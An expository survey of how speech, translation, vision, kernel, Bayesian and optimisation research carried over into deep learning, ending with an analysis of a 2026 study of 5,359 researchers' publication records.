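In *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI*, Povey, Peddinti and colleagues (2016) did without these lists by replacing the model of word sequences with a much smaller model of phone sequences and having the network produce outputs a third as often. On Switchboard, the diagram of all possible sequences then had only about 24,000 states, so a graphics processor could compute the whole sum directly. This computation took less than a fifth of the training time.

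With 300 hours of Switchboard speech, the word error rate was 18.2% for a network trained frame by frame, 16.9% after further training with lattices, and 15.5% with the new method, lattice-free MMI. The new method also had the lowest error on five other sets of recordings, from 80 to 2,100 hours. On TED talks, it only reduced the error from 11.3% with lattices to 11.2%, even though the team had removed badly transcribed recordings for the new method. The new method also helped better networks less. For a network that processed the recording in both directions, the error fell only from 14.9% with frame-by-frame training to 14.5%.

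Daniel Povey had worked on this kind of training for mixtures since at least 2003, but he did not invent MMI. The 2016 paper also credits several of its ideas, including the lower output rate and training from random weights, to recent work on CTC, the newer method that many people expected to replace HMMs. Povey and colleagues had tried CTC itself on a few hundred hours of speech but couldn't get it to beat ordinary training. They still needed a mixture system to align the recordings.

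Other researchers quickly took up lattice-free MMI. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported significant gains from it for all their networks that scored sounds. Hadian, Sameti and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-end Speech Recognition Using Lattice-free MMI*, got comparable results without the mixture system, forced alignments or state-tying trees. The last papers on Povey's publication list with lattice-free MMI in their titles date from 2020, before his work on transducers. The underlying aim outlasted the method, because CTC also raises the probability of the correct transcript given the sound.

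### Word alignment and attention

Phrase-based translation began with a program that linked each word to its translation. The attention mechanism in Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, does something similar while it translates. For output word i, a small network gives each source word j a score eᵢⱼ for how relevant it is. The translation network turns the scores into weights and uses them to average its descriptions hⱼ of the source words:

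αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Suppose the network is translating "the man" into French as "l'homme", and for the first French word "the" scores 2 and "man" scores 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the decoder receives 0.73 × h(the) + 0.27 × h(man). A word alignment would link "l'" to "the" and ignore "man". But "the" can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'" in French, depending on the noun, so the translator needs both words to choose. Phrase-based systems could handle this by storing "the man" and "l'homme" as a phrase pair.

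Attention resembles word alignment only to a limited extent. An alignment program is designed to recover links that are assumed to exist, hidden, between the words of two sentences. The network computes attention weights to produce a translation, and training adjusts them only to improve that translation. Each hⱼ also carries information about the whole sentence, so a large weight on one word doesn't mean that the network used only that word. This may help explain why Koehn and Knowles found good German-to-English translations whose attention weights rarely matched a standard alignment.

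Attention greatly improved neural translation. A network translating English to French scored 17.8 BLEU without attention and 26.8 with it, or 28.5 after longer training. The phrase-based system Moses scored 33.3. On sentences containing only words the network knew, the network with attention slightly outscored Moses, 36.2 to 35.6, although Moses had also learned from 418 million extra words of text without translations.

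Bahdanau and colleagues, who brought the idea of alignment into neural translation, were newcomers from neural network research. They described their system as a radical departure from earlier uses of networks in translation. They borrowed the word "align" and cited Koehn's textbook, but the closest earlier work they named was Alex Graves's network for generating handwriting rather than an alignment program. Alignment specialists therefore got little of the credit, and it is hard to say how much they deserved. Attention has since spread far beyond translation, because Transformers use the same kind of weighted average to relate parts of a single input to each other.

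### Back-translation

Phrase-based systems learned fluent German from large amounts of ordinary German text, but the first neural systems trained only on translated sentences. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch showed how neural systems could use untranslated text too. To train a system from English to German, they translated German sentences into English by machine and added the pairs to the training data. Although the English might contain errors, the system was learning to produce German written by people.

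The team translated 3.6 million German sentences this way, which took about a week on one graphics processor. The table shows the average BLEU gain from adding these pairs to each kind of system.

| Test | Phrase-based system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| News | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| TED talks | +0.1 | +1.2 |

The phrase-based system gained less because its language model had already learned from the German text. The neural system had no such component, so an old trick that had been only modestly useful became important. The trick did not need very good machine translations. When the English translations differed by 6 BLEU, the final German output differed by only 0.6 to 0.7.

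Sennrich and colleagues credited earlier work on back-translation in phrase-based systems by Bertoldi and Federico in 2009 and Lambert and others in 2011. So different researchers in the same field brought the idea to neural systems. Four years later, in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, Burlot and Yvon (2019) confirmed that back-translation was very effective and seemed to be the best option for neural systems, though it still didn't make full use of the available text. LLMs learn directly from text in each language, which removes much of the original reason for back-translation.

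### Pooling image patches with NetVLAD

A program that recognises places takes a photograph of a street and looks for the most similar one in a large collection whose locations are known. Before 2015, such programs usually described patches of each photograph with SIFT and combined the descriptions into one long vector. VLAD, which Hervé Jégou and others introduced in 2010, is a simpler relative of the Fisher vector. It assigns each patch description xᵢ to the nearest "visual word" and adds up the differences:

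Vₖ = Σᵢ aₖ(xᵢ) (xᵢ − cₖ)

cₖ is the centre of visual word k, and aₖ(xᵢ) is 1 if that centre is the nearest and 0 otherwise. This choice prevents training by gradient descent. If two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, a patch at 4.9 adds 4.9 to the first word's total, while a patch at 5.1 adds −4.9 to the second word's total. Anywhere else, a small movement doesn't change the choice at all, so there is no gradient to follow.

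Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues (2015), in *NetVLAD*, shared each patch among all the words, with more going to the nearer ones:

aₖ(x) = exp(−α‖x − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−α‖x − cⱼ‖²)

With α = 0.05, the patch at 4.9 now gives 52% of its weight to the first word and 48% to the second, and the patch at 5.1 does the reverse. Expanding −α‖x − cₖ‖² gives −α‖x‖² + 2αcₖ·x − α‖cₖ‖². The first term is the same for every word, so it cancels, leaving an expression of the form wₖ·x + bₖ. This is the same weighted sum that any network layer computes, and it then goes through the same exponential formula as in attention. The team then trained wₖ, bₖ and cₖ as separate parameters.

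They put this layer on top of AlexNet and trained it on Google Street View pictures of the same places at different times. On a Pittsburgh benchmark, the first match was within 25 metres of the right place for 81.0% of photographs, compared with 55.0% for an untrained combination of AlexNet and ordinary VLAD. In a smaller test, training only the new layer raised the figure from 54.5% to 80.5%, and training some of AlexNet's layers too raised it to 85.5%. The best trained network with max pooling instead of VLAD reached 69.8%, about 16 points lower, so VLAD's structure still helped when the rest of the network was trained.

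Relja Arandjelović specialised in VLAD but did not invent it. His 2013 paper with Andrew Zisserman, *All about VLAD*, had already proposed separating the centres from the rule for assigning patches. VLAD's inventors kept some of the credit because the new layer, NetVLAD, was named after their method.

The design has lasted for over a decade. SALAD, a more recent method, builds on NetVLAD but assigns the patches differently and can discard uninformative ones. Four of the 11 methods listed in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) use VLAD or SALAD, and *EfficientVPR* (2026) calls NetVLAD a cornerstone of the field.

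Researchers disagree about whether a network still needs such a layer. *SuperPlace* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added NetVLAD to a large pretrained network, compressed the result and took first place on a public leaderboard for place recognition. Five months later, in *Towards Implicit Aggregation*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported first place on the same leaderboard with no separate pooling layer. They added a few extra inputs to a Transformer and used its attention to collect information from the patches. But the starting values of those inputs mattered, and the researchers chose the centres of clusters of patches, citing NetVLAD's solution to a similar problem.

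### How well "The Bitter Lesson" fits

In his influential essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a general method that can use much more computing, through search or learning, overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he calls the effort spent building in knowledge about speech "a colossal waste".

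The part-model results fit this argument well. Training had always set the part templates, but researchers chose to divide each object into eight parts. This division helped a lot with HOG features and very little with AlexNet's. Back-translation also fits, since it turns computing time into training data. The recent place-recognition results may be another example, if Transformers can learn to pool patches without a special layer.

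Other evidence fits Sutton's lesson less well. He writes that vision researchers have discarded SIFT, but people who make 3D maps were still using it years later. He also acknowledges that modern networks build in convolution and certain invariances, which are human knowledge about images. In speech, he counts HMMs among the general methods that beat hand-built knowledge in the 1970s, yet by 2018 researchers were removing parts of the HMM recogniser as unnecessary human design. Whether a method counts as general or handcrafted depends on whether it is compared with earlier or later methods, so the lesson is easier to apply afterwards than when choosing a research topic.

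The general form of a calculation or a training goal lasted longest in these cases, with the details left for the network to learn. Attention needs no list of which words correspond, and MMI's goal of favouring the correct transcript over its rivals requires no knowledge of phonetics. Explicit parts, tied states and MMI's simplified phone model specified more of the answer, and researchers found ways to do without them within a few years. This is close to Sutton's advice to build in only methods that can discover complexity, not the discoveries themselves. NetVLAD falls in between because people chose its structure but training sets its visual words.

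These ideas are a biased sample because they all came back. Many others did not, including the grammar that researchers tried to add to phrase-based translation, so this sample is no basis for estimating what share of handcrafted ideas will be reused. Sutton's examples have the opposite bias, since he chose fields where built-in knowledge had lost.

The time scale also matters for careers. Sutton draws his lesson from 70 years of research, but says the extra computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. A doctoral student who took up NetVLAD in 2015 could have finished a thesis and spent several more years improving the method before anyone had a good reason to think it was unnecessary.

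## Kernel, Bayesian and optimisation researchers

Before 2012, many machine learning researchers worked on general methods that could learn from any kind of data, including kernels, Bayesian methods and optimisation, rather than specialising in speech, images or language. Because of deep learning, a kernel specialist could lose users in several fields at once. But some of the general theory also applied to neural networks, because a network is a mathematical function fitted to data. Optimisation researchers moved to deep learning most easily, because training a network is an optimisation problem.

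### Kernels and very wide networks

A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how similar two examples are. A kernel method scores a new example by adding up its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

If a new photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to a cat photograph weighted +1 and 0.2 to a dog photograph weighted −1, it scores 0.7, which means "cat". Support vector machines are the best-known kernel method. Training them is a convex problem, which means that if no small change improves a solution, no other solution is better. Researchers could therefore prove that training would succeed.

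The drawback was the amount of computation, since a million training examples make about half a trillion pairs to compare. In *Random Kitchen Sinks*, a talk from his time at Intel Labs Berkeley, Rahimi presented a shortcut that replaced much of the optimisation with random choices. It could fit millions of examples in a few minutes. He and Benjamin Recht had published an early version of this idea, random features, in 2007.

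Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a neural network has a kernel too. Let ∇f(x) be the list of how much the network's output for x would change if each weight rose slightly. The kernel multiplies two such lists together, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

When a training step corrects the output for x′, it also changes the output for x, by about η × K(x, x′) × (error at x′). If the output for x′ is too low by 2, K is 3 and η is 0.01, the output for x rises by 0.06.

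In an ordinary network, the kernel K changes during training, but Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant if the layers are infinitely wide. Training such a network therefore amounts to running a kernel method. With squared error, the network's error splits into separate patterns, and each shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ depends on the kernel. At t = 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.1 still has 61%. This gives a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow patterns, which may be mostly noise. Jacot and colleagues also proved that, under some further conditions, training reaches the best possible fit. Vision researchers had wanted such a guarantee in 2012, but this one applied only to infinitely wide networks.

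The result leaves out the main advantage of deep learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that the hidden layers of such a network barely change during training, so it never learns a representation suited to the task. The theory therefore tends to overestimate how much data real networks need. They illustrate the difference with a network of 200 units that learns to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved, although its error still fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions that the smaller network used. Researchers call the first kind of training "lazy" and the second "rich".

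By studying the two kinds of training, theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and step size so that wide networks stay in the rich regime. Engineers can then choose a step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The kernel theory may also describe fine-tuning of language models fairly well, since the weights change little. Knowledge of kernels has mostly helped people explain and set up networks, and kernel methods themselves did not regain their earlier position.

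### Bayesian methods

Bayesian researchers describe what they don't know with probabilities and update them using Bayes's rule. Suppose a photograph x of a face depends on a few hidden numbers z, such as the direction of the light. To find the probable values of z exactly, a program would have to add up over every possible combination, which is usually impossible. Variational inference instead looks for the best approximation q within a simple family, such as bell curves, by making this quantity as large as possible:

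L = average over q of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the hidden numbers explain the photograph well. The second term measures how much q differs from the distribution of the hidden numbers assumed before anyone saw the photograph, and keeps the two close.

Older versions often solved this problem separately for each example. In the variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, one network reads a photograph and outputs the centre μ and width σ of q, and another turns z back into a photograph. Picking z at random would normally leave backpropagation with no gradient to follow. Kingma and Welling avoided this by writing

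z = μ + σε

where ε comes from a fixed bell curve. If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 1.2, z is 2.6, and raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1. The network can therefore learn μ and σ by gradient descent. As the abstract reprinted in AIhub's *Congratulations to the ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners* (2024) explains, the aim was to do such inference on large datasets. ICLR gave the paper its first award for lasting impact, crediting it with leading the integration of deep learning and probabilistic inference.

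Welling was one of the Bayesian researchers who moved to neural networks. In 2011 he and Yee Whye Teh had published a way to do Bayesian learning on small batches of data by adding noise to gradient steps. He could keep using probability in his work on neural networks, because a network could do the part of the calculation that had been too slow.

Researchers also used Gaussian processes, another Bayesian method, to choose network settings. A Gaussian process uses a kernel to predict how well an untried setting will work and how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose one step size gave an error of −2 relative to the average, where 1 unit is the typical variation. An untried step size with a similarity of 0.8 to it has a predicted error of −1.6 and an uncertainty of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. One with a similarity of 0.1 has a predicted error of −0.2 and an uncertainty of about 1. One common rule subtracts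 twice the uncertainty from the prediction and tries the step size with the lowest result. The results here are −2.8 and −2.2, so the program tries the more similar step size first.

This saves training runs, but Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that practitioners often still need extensive search, manual tuning and intuition. Gaussian processes are also relevant to theory, because an infinitely wide network with random starting weights is a Gaussian process.

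### From AdaGrad to Adam and Muon

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight, which works badly when some features are rare. In a classifier of film reviews, the weight for "film" gets a correction at almost every step, but the weight for "unwatchable" gets one only occasionally. AdaGrad, from Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, divides each weight's step by the size of its gradients g so far:

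w ← w − α g / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₜ²)

If the gradient for "film" has been 1 at each of 100 steps, its latest step has size α/10, while "unwatchable" gets a full step of α when it first appears with a gradient of 1. The method came from online learning, the study of programs that make decisions one at a time without knowing what data comes next.

AdaGrad's sum keeps growing, so its steps eventually become tiny. According to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016), Geoffrey Hinton proposed a remedy, RMSProp, in an online course and never published it as a paper. It replaces the sum with a running average that gradually forgets old gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined the advantages of the two methods and added a running average of the gradient itself:

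m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − α m / √v

The full method also corrects for both averages starting at zero. With the recommended α of 0.001, a weight moves by about 0.001 per step whether its gradient is always 1 or always 100. If the gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, m stays near zero and the weight barely moves. This makes it easier to choose a workable step size in advance.

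Kingma and Ba used online learning theory to prove a guarantee for Adam, but only for convex problems, which exclude neural networks. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) reports that later researchers found an error in the proof and showed that Adam can fail to converge even on convex problems. Adam's use kept growing anyway, and in 2025 ICLR gave the Adam paper its award for lasting impact. Optimisation researchers' ideas about step sizes transferred to deep learning much better than their guarantees did.

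Two of AdaGrad's inventors, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer, went on to work on optimisation for deep learning. Hazan was at IBM and Singer at Google when Duchi and colleagues presented the first version of AdaGrad in 2010. In *Google AI Princeton*, Hazan and Singer (2018) announced a new Google laboratory whose first subject was optimisation for large-scale machine learning. *Bio and CV*, on Hazan's website, lists him as the laboratory's co-founder and director and as a Princeton professor. The publication database dblp lists Singer as a co-author of a 2017 paper on random features for kernels and a 2018 paper on a new optimiser, Shampoo.

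Adam treats a matrix of weights as a list of unrelated numbers. Shampoo tracks how the gradients in different rows and columns vary together. SOAP, a later method, uses this information to rotate the gradient into better coordinates, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. Muon, introduced in 2024, stores less. It replaces the averaged gradient matrix, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, with approximately UVᵀ. If this matrix has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both become about 1.

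In 2014 Kingma and Ba considered such higher-order methods, which use more information than the gradient alone, ill-suited to large, noisy problems. By 2026 the case for them was much stronger. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports these results for a language model with 760 million weights. AdamW is a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and FOAM is the paper's version of SOAP that needs fewer computing resources.

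| Optimiser | Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | Optimiser memory (AdamW = 1) | Time per step (AdamW = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 2.25 | 1.17 |

The choice of optimiser also depends on whether data or training time is scarce. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained pairs of small models from the same starting weights, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. When both saw the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, Muon was better on images but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language, because the basic version of Muon they used spent over half its time computing updates. The equal-time results may not hold for larger models or faster code. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found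 that SOAP and Muon both consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of weights.

Even so, Khona and colleagues describe Adam-style optimisers as the most common for training language models, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW the standard, though it notes that the Kimi K2 line uses Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most of the network and AdamW for some parts, including the layers that take in and predict words.

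### The alchemy exchange

In December 2017, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference then called NIPS, gave its test-of-time award to Rahimi and Recht's 2007 paper on random features. In his award talk, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, which also produced useful results without a sound understanding of why.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht clarified that they were asking mainly for better experiments, not more theorems. They wrote that researchers too often tried things until a benchmark score improved, and should also run simple, controlled experiments to find out why a method worked. They regarded "because it worked" as "a justification of last resort". They also argued that people adjust networks until gradient descent can train them, so a faster optimiser may give worse results on new data because nobody designed the network for it.

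They also corrected the talk. One of its examples of unstable training came from a software bug that rounded Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 1, causing divisions by zero. Rahimi had also left out a sentence praising batch normalisation, a widely used way of rescaling values inside a network. They thought nobody had explained why it worked so well.

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. The telescope came before optical theory and the steam engine before thermodynamics, he argued, because theorists rarely study something complicated until it is useful. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. In his view, researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because the networks lacked guarantees, and had turned to convex methods that were easier to analyse but worked less well. He counted random features, the subject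 of Rahimi's award, among these methods. He wrote that anyone unhappy with the theory should work on it.

LeCun was right that a lack of guarantees had put researchers off neural networks, although limited computing power and poor benchmark results had done so too. His argument is weaker against the request for controlled experiments, because researchers can run those without waiting for a theory. Unexplained success also caused problems. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt showed in the magazine *Queue* that other researchers had repeated the inventors' speculative explanation of batch normalisation as fact, though some later work suggested it was wrong. Steinhardt admitted to presenting speculation as explanation in his own work.

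Rahimi, who had started with kernels, was by then working on AI at Google. According to *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues followed up in 2018 with specific proposals, such as removing a system's parts one at a time to see which ones matter. The dispute continued. Kolter (2024), who works on optimisation and machine learning, offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in the talk *Is this really science?* *Position* (2025) argues that machine learning conferences still accept flawed papers and need a formal place for refutations.

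Theory has made some progress since 2017, partly through the simple experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted. Simon and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained three kinds of network with various step sizes, using the whole dataset at every step. For a bowl-shaped error with curvature c, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc at each step, so it diverges if c is above 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 25 the distance grows by half at each step. In the experiment, the curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the networks kept learning. Classical optimisation theory gave the right limit but did not predict that the networks would keep learning there.

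Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a future theory, but still call training large models "more alchemy than science". Nguyen thinks benchmarks and testing have taken the place of understanding. LeCun's prediction that useful systems would come before explanations has held up, and so has Rahimi and Recht's complaint that explanations lag behind.

### Which skills transferred

The researchers named here are again prominent, so the publication records of thousands of machine learning authors are better evidence of how many of their colleagues moved to deep learning. The table combines these cases with those from speech, vision, translation and language. Its ratings are judgements, since no study has measured the value of each skill separately.

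| Skill | How well it transferred | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Well | Variational autoencoders; training criteria for speech recognisers | Moderate: clear examples, mostly from leading researchers |
| Optimisation | Well, except for guarantees | AdaGrad's influence on Adam; Shampoo's on SOAP | Strong for ideas, weak for careers |
| Experimental design | Probably well | R-CNN's tests of training choices; Edinburgh's side-by-side translation systems | Weak to moderate: hard to separate from other skills |
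| Data and evaluation | Very well | Translation quality; artificial tables; checking labels and answers | Strong: similar findings in several fields |
| Software | Well for fast or widely shared code, less well for routine programming | Kaldi and faster speech networks; shared tools that let new language students catch up | Moderate: mixed results |
| Method-specific tuning | Poorly, sometimes after a delay of years | Speaker normalisation in speech; part templates in vision; negation rules in sentiment analysis | Strong for the loss of value, weak for its effect on careers |

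## What the publication records of 5,359 researchers show

After deep learning took over machine learning, researchers whose new papers stayed close to their old ones published more but received slightly fewer citations per paper. Bao, Lu and Li's *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2026) found this by following 5,359 people through 20 years of publications. The group includes everyone who had a paper at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, so it doesn't favour people who became well known later. But the main calculation leaves out about half of them and can't show how many gave up research.

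### Measuring how far people moved

Bao and colleagues collected all 22,651 papers from the two conferences between 2003 and 2022. They treat 2013 as the first year of the new era, and by then the average member of the group had been publishing for more than ten years. For each year in which someone had a paper at the conferences, they recorded three things:

- Productivity is the number of papers.
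- Impact is the papers' average citation percentile. A paper at the 70th percentile has more citations than 70% of the papers from the same conference and year.
- Persistence is how closely the year's papers resemble the author's earlier papers at the two conferences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

To measure persistence, they used SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers and their citations. It turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and papers on related subjects get similar lists. Most researchers have more old papers than new ones, and comparing a large set of texts with a small one tends to make the two look less alike than they are, so the program compares sets of equal size. If someone has 12 earlier papers and two new ones, it picks two of the 12 at random, compares them with the new pair, repeats this 1,000 times and averages the results. The average score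 was about 41.

As a check, the team also sorted all the papers into 30 topics and compared each author's old and new mix of topics:

similarity = Σₖ pₖqₖ / (√Σₖ pₖ² × √Σₖ qₖ²)

Here pₖ is the share of a researcher's earlier work on topic k, and qₖ is that topic's share of their new work. Suppose a researcher's earlier work was 80% on kernels and 20% on theory, and their new work is 80% on neural networks and 20% on kernels. The similarity is 0.16 / 0.68, or about 0.24. Both measures gave similar results for impact.

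The main calculation is a regression, which estimates how impact varies with persistence when other things stay the same:

impactᵢₜ = β₁Pᵢₜ + β₂(Pᵢₜ × afterₜ) + controls + αᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

Pᵢₜ is the persistence of author i in year t, and "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The author effect αᵢ is each person's usual level of impact, so the regression compares a person's more persistent years with the same person's less persistent years. The year effect γₜ accounts for anything that changed for everybody at once, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained. The controls are the author's results in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of the co-authors. β₁ measures how persistence was related to impact before 2013, and β₂ measures how much that relationship changed afterwards.

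### Fewer citations per paper, but more papers

Before 2013, persistence made no measurable difference to impact. Afterwards, ten more points of similarity was associated with about 1.8 percentile points less impact (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.8). With that difference, an author's papers that would usually have reached the 50th percentile would have reached about the 48th.

The same ten points were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, compared with 0.23 before 2013. An extra 0.28 papers is substantial, since many of these researchers published only one or two a year at the conferences, but most of that difference existed before deep learning arrived.

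Persistence alone explains only 0.4% of the variation in researchers' citation impact, and the full model explains about 3%. A researcher deciding in 2014 whether to drop kernel methods could reasonably have been more concerned with the quality of their next idea.

The penalty also took years to appear. Bao and colleagues estimated it separately for each year and found it close to zero from 2013 to 2015. It then grew unevenly, and by 2022 ten points of similarity meant a loss of about 2.8 percentile points compared with 2012. Researchers who waited two or three years before changing direction therefore lost little by waiting, at least in citations. This fits the experience of speech researchers, who could put off learning pretraining until it was no longer needed.

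The 2026 version of the paper divides researchers into ten bands by how much their work overlaps with their earlier work, and finds no peak in impact gains at moderate overlap. An earlier version reported that impact rose most at 25% to 50% overlap, which suggested that a moderate change of direction was best. The table shows differences from the 30–40 band after 2013 and leaves out the highest and lowest bands, where the estimates are very imprecise. The last column multiplies the number of papers by their average percentile, so two papers at the 60th percentile count as 1.2.

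| Similarity to earlier work | Citation percentile | Papers per year | Papers × percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +2.9 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| 20–30 | +1.4 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| 30–40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–50 | −1.8 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| 50–60 | −3.0 | +0.54 | +0.22 |
| 60–70 | −4.3 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| 70–80 | −6.9 | +1.81 | +0.72 |
| 80–90 | −8.5 | +3.43 | +1.43 |

The 25–50% range had seemed special because most researchers were in it. It holds 60% of the yearly records and 68% of those in the top tenth for impact. Moving further worked better for researchers hoping for one widely cited paper, but staying put was better for those judged on total output.

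Part of the link with productivity may come from the way the team measured persistence. Suppose a researcher has always alternated between two topics. In a year with one paper, the program will often compare it with an old paper on the other topic and find little similarity. In a year with six papers, both sets will probably contain both topics. If the program averages each set before comparing them, the productive year will look more persistent, even though the researcher didn't change direction in either year. The size of the link does depend on the measure. A rise in persistence of one standard deviation (the typical spread between records) was associated with 0.25 more papers a year when the team used SPECTER2 on the previous five years of work, but only 0.08 more when they used topics.

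### Who changed least

In a second regression, which predicted persistence, each additional paper published in the previous year was associated with similarity more than three points higher. Larger teams, and teams whose members had often worked together, also changed less. Bao and colleagues conclude that successful researchers adapted more slowly because they had found a strategy that worked.

The evidence is fairly good for productivity, apart from the measurement problem above, but weak for citations, since ten more percentile points of impact in the previous year went with only about 0.15 points more similarity. The regression also pools all 20 years, so it may describe how busy teams behave at any time, such as writing several papers from one project, rather than how they reacted to deep learning.

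In the regression on impact, a better-cited year tended to come before a worse one. The method would produce this pattern even if the order were pure luck, so the result doesn't show that success fades. Suppose someone has only two years of papers, with impacts of 40 and 60. The author effect sets their usual level at 50, so one year is below average and the other is above. Whichever comes first, the regression gives a negative relationship between one year's impact and the next. The economist Stephen Nickell described this bias in 1981. It is worst when there are few years per person, and here there are about four.

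### A weaker result from matched pairs

Bao and colleagues also compared researchers who had similar records before 2013. They divided those who kept publishing at the conferences into a more persistent and a less persistent half, then paired members of one half with members of the other. The two researchers in each pair had similar earlier productivity, impact, co-authors and career length, and their earlier work had been similarly close to deep learning. This gave 926 pairs.

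The more persistent member of each pair published 0.84 more papers a year on average. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. This test is less sensitive than the regression because it gives each person one label for a whole decade, so a researcher who stayed with kernels until 2017 and then switched might be placed in either half. Even so, it would probably have shown a large drop in impact. Together, the two analyses suggest that among people who stayed at these conferences, the more persistent were cited slightly less and published more, with stronger evidence for the difference in output.

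### The people the regression leaves out

The regression on impact covers 2,739 of the 5,359 authors. The other 2,620 almost certainly published in only one year, which excludes them because measuring persistence requires an earlier paper for comparison. Many were probably students or visitors from other fields. Authors who published in 2005 and 2008 and then stopped are in the regression, but they add nothing to the estimate for the years after 2013.

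The regression would miss the largest losses if the researchers who refused to change could no longer get papers accepted. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared people who left the conferences with people who stayed. Low productivity before 2013 was the best predictor of leaving. One standard deviation more productivity multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.45, which would turn a 50% chance into 31%. People with fewer citations and shorter careers were also more likely to leave. After accounting for productivity, citations and career length, persistence before 2013 made no clear difference.

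This makes it less likely that people left because they were stubborn, but a person's habits before 2013 don't show how they responded to deep learning or whether they had worked on a method it replaced. For example, a kernel specialist who often changed applications would have scored as flexible.

The team then added the researchers who had left back into the data under different assumptions. If they had all continued at their own earlier level of impact, the penalty for ten points of similarity would be 1.9 percentile points, slightly more than in the main result. If they had all dropped to zero, or to the bottom 1%, the penalty would disappear. Bao and colleagues consider the last two assumptions too extreme, partly because the leavers' older papers continued to attract citations. That seems right, but the first assumption is generous, since it supposes that leaving did not reduce anyone's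 impact. The result therefore depends heavily on what happened to the researchers who left, whom nobody tracked.

The number of group members publishing each year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, then recovered to 841 by 2022. Much of the first drop results from how the team chose the group. It includes people whose only paper appeared in 2012 but excludes anyone who first published in 2013, so the number would have fallen that year even without AlexNet. Bao and colleagues attribute the recovery to the time it took people to adapt. Growth in the conferences could also have made it easier to return.

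### What similarity misses

A persistence score measures how much a researcher's methods changed, but not which methods they changed to. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and kept doing so would score high, although they had no need to retrain. Someone who left kernel methods for another statistical method would score low without having learned any deep learning. If many of the persistent researchers already worked on neural networks, the penalty for staying with an older method may be larger than the average penalty for persistence.

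There is some evidence that it mattered how close researchers' earlier work was to deep learning. Bao and colleagues used papers full of terms such as "convolution" and "backpropagation" to locate deep learning among all the others, then measured how near each author's earlier work was to it. Authors just above the midpoint on this measure published about 0.16 more papers a year after 2013 than those just below it, though their impact was not clearly different. Applying the same measure to each author's later papers would show who moved towards deep learning, which is closer to what a displaced researcher would want to know.

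Persistent authors might also have lost citations because their topics went out of fashion. To test this, the team ranked each paper only against others on the same topic from the same year. The penalty fell by about a fifth, so fashion explains part of it. However, the team used only 30 topics, so a single topic can still include both an old approach and a new one.

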